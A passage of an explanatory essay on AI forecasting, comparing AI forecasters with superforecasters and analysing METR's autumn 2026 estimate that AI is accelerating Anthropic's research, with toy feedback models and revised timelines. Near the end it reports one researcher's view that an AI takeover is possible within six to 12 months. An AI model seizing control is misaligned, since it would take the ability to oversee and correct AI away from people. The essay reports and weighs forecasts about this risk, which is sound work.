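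The professionals remain stronger as individuals. In summer 2026, four of the ten ranked above every bot. Individual rankings depend more on luck, but luck should have favoured the bots, because there were 274 of them and only ten professionals. ForecastBench compares AI with the superforecasters' median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's. An AI that matches the median may still be less accurate than the best individuals or a team that works together for months.

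AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang estimates he spent less than 150 hours building the winning bot, which beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and de Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. The Cup also rewards entrants for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which favours bots that can check the news and update their forecasts constantly.

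Some developers point to betting profits instead. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is hard to dismiss as luck, but people who lost money with similar bots have less reason to publicize their results.

### Conditional and long-range questions

Governments and companies often want conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if there is a recession. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a recession and a 10% chance of a crash. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 2%, and the chance of a crash given a recession is

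2% ÷ 20% = 10%

If recessions often bring crashes, the chance of both might be 8%, and the chance of a crash given a recession would be 40%. The separate forecasts for a recession and a crash would be the same whether or not the two were connected, so accuracy on them doesn't show that a forecaster understands the connection.

AI systems were weak at forecasting combinations of events in 2024. When Karger and colleagues added questions about pairs of events to the ordinary ones, the superforecasters' lead over the best AI roughly doubled, from 0.026 to 0.054. The superforecasters hadn't answered the added questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their forecasts for the individual events as if the events were unrelated, which probably understates how well the superforecasters would have done. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions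 around 2025 and again found AI significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the top superforecasters. Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, but a company's confidence in its own product is weak evidence of accuracy.

Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. A bad economy might help one party win an election and then continue after the vote, which would make the winner look responsible. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

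AI forecasters have no long-range record. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but the first ten-year questions won't resolve until 2034. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the questions resolved so far had the shortest deadlines. People still ask AI forecasters about distant events. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which he and a Metaculus director asked the site's AI tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

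### Can AI forecast AI?

Nobody appears to have published scores for these systems on questions about AI progress. Metaculus includes AI among its contest topics but doesn't report results by topic. The limited evidence is discouraging. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.90. One such miss could easily be bad luck, but it would follow several years in which skilled human forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark results.

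AI forecasters could easily repeat that mistake. In its prompt for its own bots, Metaculus reminds them to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible advice for most questions, but AI benchmarks have been an exception. Telling a model to assume fast AI progress may not help much. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that a model then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies.

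The same weakness can affect forecasts on other subjects. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance of halving the rate of colds, explaining that this would be very hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If the 7% leaves out the possibility of such an acceleration, it could be too low, and anyone using the forecast would need an AI timeline to correct it.

More success on short questions would do little to settle which timeline is right. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in any given year and another gives it 20%. Over ten years their forecasts are far apart:

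1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Two forecasters who give AGI a 3% and a 20% chance of arriving within a year would answer about 0.8% and 5.4% on a question that closes in three months. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0029, a difference about a seventh the size of GPT-4.5's gap to the superforecasters. A full year without AGI would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.97 ÷ 0.80). Skill at forecasting elections and oil prices doesn't make up for this weak evidence, because those subjects have many past cases to learn from and AGI has none.

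AI forecasters could still help forecast AI timelines if people asked them many shorter-term questions, such as when a model will reach a certain time horizon or how much a company will earn. A system could answer hundreds of these for a few dollars each and build the track record on AI that it now lacks. Some of that record may come from a contest that Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus are planning for 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* says that AI agents can win prizes and that Metaculus will publish its own AI forecasts on every question.

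## Forecasting when AI speeds up AI research, autumn 2026

If AI speeds up AI research, each advance brings the next one sooner, and a trend line fitted to the years when people did all the research will give dates that are too late. A forecaster can also give dates that are too early, by crediting one fast year to AI and extending the trend when the cause was a burst of spending that companies can't repeat.

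Davidson and the AI Futures Project had already built this feedback into their models, but they had to guess how strong it was. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of its strength based on Anthropic's internal data. Within a week, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, in Lifland's case by about three years.

### A toy model of feedback

A short formula shows why the strength of the feedback matters so much. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let *x* be AI progress from today onwards, counted in historical years, so that *x* = 1 is as much progress as AI used to make in one calendar year. Let *s* be today's speed-up, which is the current rate of progress divided by the historical rate. Let *f* be the factor by which the speed-up grows with each historical year of progress. Then, with *t* as calendar time in years,

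d*x*/d*t* = *s* × *f*ˣ

If *f* is 1, the speed-up never changes. With *s* at 1.7, each year brings 1.7 historical years of progress, so the trend is still a straight line, only steeper. For any other *f*, solving the equation gives

*x* = −ln(1 − *s* × *t* × ln *f*) ÷ ln *f*

If *f* is above 1, this goes to infinity when *t* reaches 1 ÷ (*s* × ln *f*). With *s* at 1.7 and *f* at 2, that takes

1 ÷ (1.7 × 0.693) ≈ 0.85 years

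or about ten months. Real progress can't be infinite, so the formula must fail before then. Experiments take time to run and factories take time to make chips, which puts some ceiling on the speed-up. The last two rows of the table add one.

| Growth of the speed-up, *f* | Historical years of progress in the first year | Formula diverges after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 | never |
| 1 | 1.7 | never |
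| 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 years |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 years |
| 2 | unlimited | 0.85 years |
| 2, with the speed-up capped at 5 | 3.8 | never |
| 2, with the speed-up capped at 3 | 2.7 | never |

Better AI can do more of the research, which raises *f*. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and experiments need computing power that AI can't quickly supply, both of which lower *f*. If these limits outweigh the gain from better AI, *f* is below 1 and the speed-up fades. Whether the formula diverges depends only on *f* and the ceiling, but *s* affects the date. With *f* at 2, the formula diverges after 1.1 years if *s* is 1.3 and after about six months if *s* is 3.

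### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to long extracts Zvi quotes from the report, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training computation and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, counts of merged code, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to their models.

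The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

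Anthropic had itself reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, Infobae reports. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Any such ratio depends on where the analyst splits the data. In an earlier analysis of its own index, Anthropic compared growth before and after several models. With the split at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the split at Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The later split left only a couple of months of data to measure the new rate, which is much weaker evidence than a full year of faster growth. The 4.3 was therefore not a serious estimate of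 lasting growth, but it shows how unstable the ratio is when the fast period is short.

Faster growth is not necessarily due to AI. METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it calls very uncertain, and thinks that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Taking 1.9 as the total, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of

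1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

which is the value of *s* in the toy model. (The 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 was a total, with no share taken out for other causes.) If the true total is 1.3 and the share is still 80%, the AI factor is about 1.2. If the total is 3, it is 2.6.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and that its fully autonomous work has contributed less so far. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

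METR had thought these conclusions unlikely. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to overcome both. Most of the METR staff on the project now believe this has happened, but they still disagree among themselves.

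### What outsiders can't check

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages and submitted it to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and could disclose how much they depended on the removed material. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgment much more than is ideal for a question this important.

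Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the cuts prevent anyone outside the two organisations from checking the 80% figure. Unlike the growth in index scores, which is measured, the share due to AI is a judgment based on evidence that readers can't see.

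Seeing that evidence might not settle the matter either, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. Anthropic staff also collected data and did some of the analysis. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly, although it had invited an evaluator that had criticised its earlier claims.

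METR lists several reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, the index covers tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The speed-up is measured relative to that earlier growth, so if the company's normal growth rate was a fifth higher than the one METR used, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

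METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, more automation may follow, and the index has sometimes understated AI's practical effects.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. In the toy model, bottlenecks determine *f* and the ceiling, which are the inputs that matter most. The public has the least evidence about these inputs because Anthropic removed the detailed analysis.

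Anthropic's own account also changed during the year. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. By August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a second review, published alongside the November assessment, METR judged that the August report understated the speedup.

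McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish a report with its own analysis in the following weeks. The report was to cover where the company stood under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

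### Why faster staff don't mean equally faster progress

When a company's employees work twice as fast, AI progress becomes less than twice as fast, because part of it comes from larger training runs and researchers also have to wait for experiments. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast therefore requires speeding up researchers' work by a much larger factor.

Suppose half of AI progress comes from more training computation and half from better algorithms, roughly the split in the later estimates that Alexander compared with Cotra's. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. Their rate of improvement must rise by a factor of

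(1.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 2.4

Suppose also that this rate grows with the square root of researchers' effective labour, because they also need computing power for experiments. The labour must then grow by a factor of 2.4², or about 5.8. With a cube root, the factor would be about 14. Both rules are guesses, but they show that modest overall progress can be consistent with very large claims from individual employees.

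In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A true uplift of 12 would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 2.2 under the square-root rule and about 1.6 under the cube-root rule. Either would fit METR's estimate. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do.

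Other self-reports support that caution. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, participants' median estimates were that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. AI may help most with tasks that people would otherwise have skipped. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter test: AI would have to be as useful to the company as giving every technical employee four working hours for each one they have now, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely.

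Records of finished work are harder to exaggerate. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Research output need not rise as much as code does. If it grew with the cube root of code, for example, eight times as much code would double it. Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, so the true gain is smaller if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. Kwa presents the estimate as his own and notes that others at METR disagree.

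AI working alone looked much less impressive in an experiment METR ran in July. The experiment used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve a late, already highly efficient version.

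At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. Anthropic's newer internal models may do better. The result is consistent with what Anthropic's researchers told METR, that AI speeds people up more than it replaces them. A forecast of fully automated research has to assume that AI will get much better at working without people.

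### The forecasts of 10 November

The AI Futures Project accepted METR's estimate and redid its forecasts in five days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also derive an AI speed-up of 1.7 from METR's report. In August, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, and the other versions score worse.

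All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning AI that could replace a leading company's human researchers, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The group calculates that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February it had graded the speed-up as the scenario's least accurate prediction, at 17% of the predicted pace. The estimate could have changed this much in nine months because AI became far more useful, or because such estimates depend heavily on who makes them and what data they use. The earlier estimate relied on METR's experiments with outside programmers, and the new one on internal data from a single company.

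The group used several simple methods and one complicated one.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
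| A toy model by Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The full model, filtered to match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The straight-line extension of research taste reaches the milestone in 2027 at the recent pace, with no further help from automation. Davidson's model includes feedback from automation, but its date depends on the assumption that better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips, which is close to assuming that *f* is above 1.

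For the filtered forecast, the group keeps only the simulation runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026 and looks at what happens next. In these runs, AI's research taste is usually already as good as a typical human researcher's, so the Superhuman AI Researcher is close.

The filter treats the speed-up as known, although METR does not. Suppose a forecaster trusted the August model and gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. Suppose she also thinks that METR would be five times as likely to report such a figure if it were true as if it weren't. Her new probability is

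(0.04 × 5) ÷ (0.04 × 5 + 0.96 × 1) ≈ 17%

To reach even 50%, she would have to think the report was 24 times as likely if the figure were true as if it were false. A forecaster who ends up much more confident than this must have stopped trusting the August model or have other evidence. Both were true of Lifland and colleagues to some extent. They call METR's report the largest of many influences, and they look for errors in both the inputs and the structure of their model. They describe this work as highly preliminary and reach no strong conclusions. So the filtered forecast comes from a model that its builders think failed, for reasons they haven't identified.

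Adding a second condition, that AI sped up progress by 1.2 in May, makes the filtered forecast later, because those two figures imply slower growth than most of the surviving runs. The toy model shows how sensitive the answer is to the earlier figure. In that model, 1 divided by the speed-up falls by the same amount every month. From May to November it fell from 1/1.2 to 1/1.7, or from 0.833 to 0.588. At that rate it reaches zero, and the formula diverges, after another

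0.588 ÷ (0.833 − 0.588) × 6 months ≈ 14 months

which is January 2028. If AI had not sped up research at all in May, the same calculation gives July 2027. If the speed-up in May was already 1.4, it gives March 2029. An error of 0.2 in a quantity that nobody can measure that precisely shifts the result by up to 14 months.

The agreement among the methods is again less reassuring than it looks, because most of them rely partly on Anthropic's figures or on METR's estimate based on those figures. A mistake in that evidence would shift many of the dates together. The group posted quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It warned of possible modelling errors but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

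### How others read the evidence

Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from public data. He agrees that Anthropic has sped up but thinks much of this was Anthropic catching up with the leaders. Epoch AI's public index partly supports him, since the best score from any company rose at a steady rate of about 15 points a year from 2024 through September 2026. Zvi replies that this trend leaves out the strongest models, which the companies haven't released. That is true, but companies also had unreleased models in earlier years, so a fair comparison needs internal scores for both periods, which METR had only for Anthropic.

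Naam also reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. This conflicts with METR's conclusion less than it seems to, because METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on many of these inputs and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders without those figures can't repeat its assessment.

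His other objection is about how much AI can do alone. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings:

log₂(33) ≈ 5.0

With a doubling every five months, roughly the rate that OpenAI's data implied at a 50% success rate, AI would close the gap in a little over two years. Naam expects it to take longer because he finds slower growth at an 80% success rate.

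Both Naam and METR could be right about the present. A researcher who hands AI dozens of short tasks a day and checks the results can work much faster, even if AI fails at most long projects. They disagree about how soon AI will be able to complete whole projects, as a Superhuman AI Researcher must. OpenAI's and Google's data are evidence against that happening by early 2027. They are weaker evidence against 2028 or 2029, since a few years of exponential growth can close even a hundredfold gap.

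People who accept METR's findings also disagree about what follows from them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed. He expects very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months.

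Zvi doubts that the report justified such large changes of mind. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in its document for Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasters who believed that figure should have found 1.9 only mildly surprising. Others had some reason to doubt it, since METR had rejected the reasoning in the company's February report, and confirmation from an independent group with access to the data is real evidence. But forecasters who expected METR to confirm Anthropic's figures should have moved their dates before it did.

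### Assuming that nobody slows down

Like the August forecasts, the AI Futures Project's new dates are conditional: they assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

That assumption mattered more in late 2026 than it had a year earlier. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not.

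To turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, a forecaster needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance of reaching the milestone despite it. Suppose she gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is as likely as not. Her overall probability is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

Her median is in 2027 if nobody slows down, but her overall median is later because it allows for the chance that somebody does. Two people can agree about the technology and still give different dates if one gives a conditional median and the other an overall median. Reporters who shorten "2027 if nobody slows down" to "2027" make the forecast sound bolder than it is.

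The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If one company stopped training its newest models for two weeks after a security incident, that would hardly excuse a forecast that was wrong by two years. If every leading company halved its rate of progress, the forecast would no longer apply. In the toy model, halving *s* at the start doubles the time to divergence, from 10 months to 20. Most real slowdowns would fall between these cases, and nobody has specified how long or widespread a slowdown must be to count as "substantial". A usable question would define that in advance, for example by naming the companies and the number of weeks without frontier training.

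Lifland and colleagues also hope the condition of their forecast won't be met, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If enough people believe the forecast and act on it, there will be no way to check whether it was right.

Forecasters could test the feedback itself sooner if METR repeated its assessment. If the speed-up was 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, the toy model predicts about 2.9 by May 2027. Without further feedback, the speed-up would stay at 1.7. METR's range for Anthropic's total acceleration in October runs from 1.3 to 3, which includes both values, so a second assessment would need to be much more precise to distinguish them.
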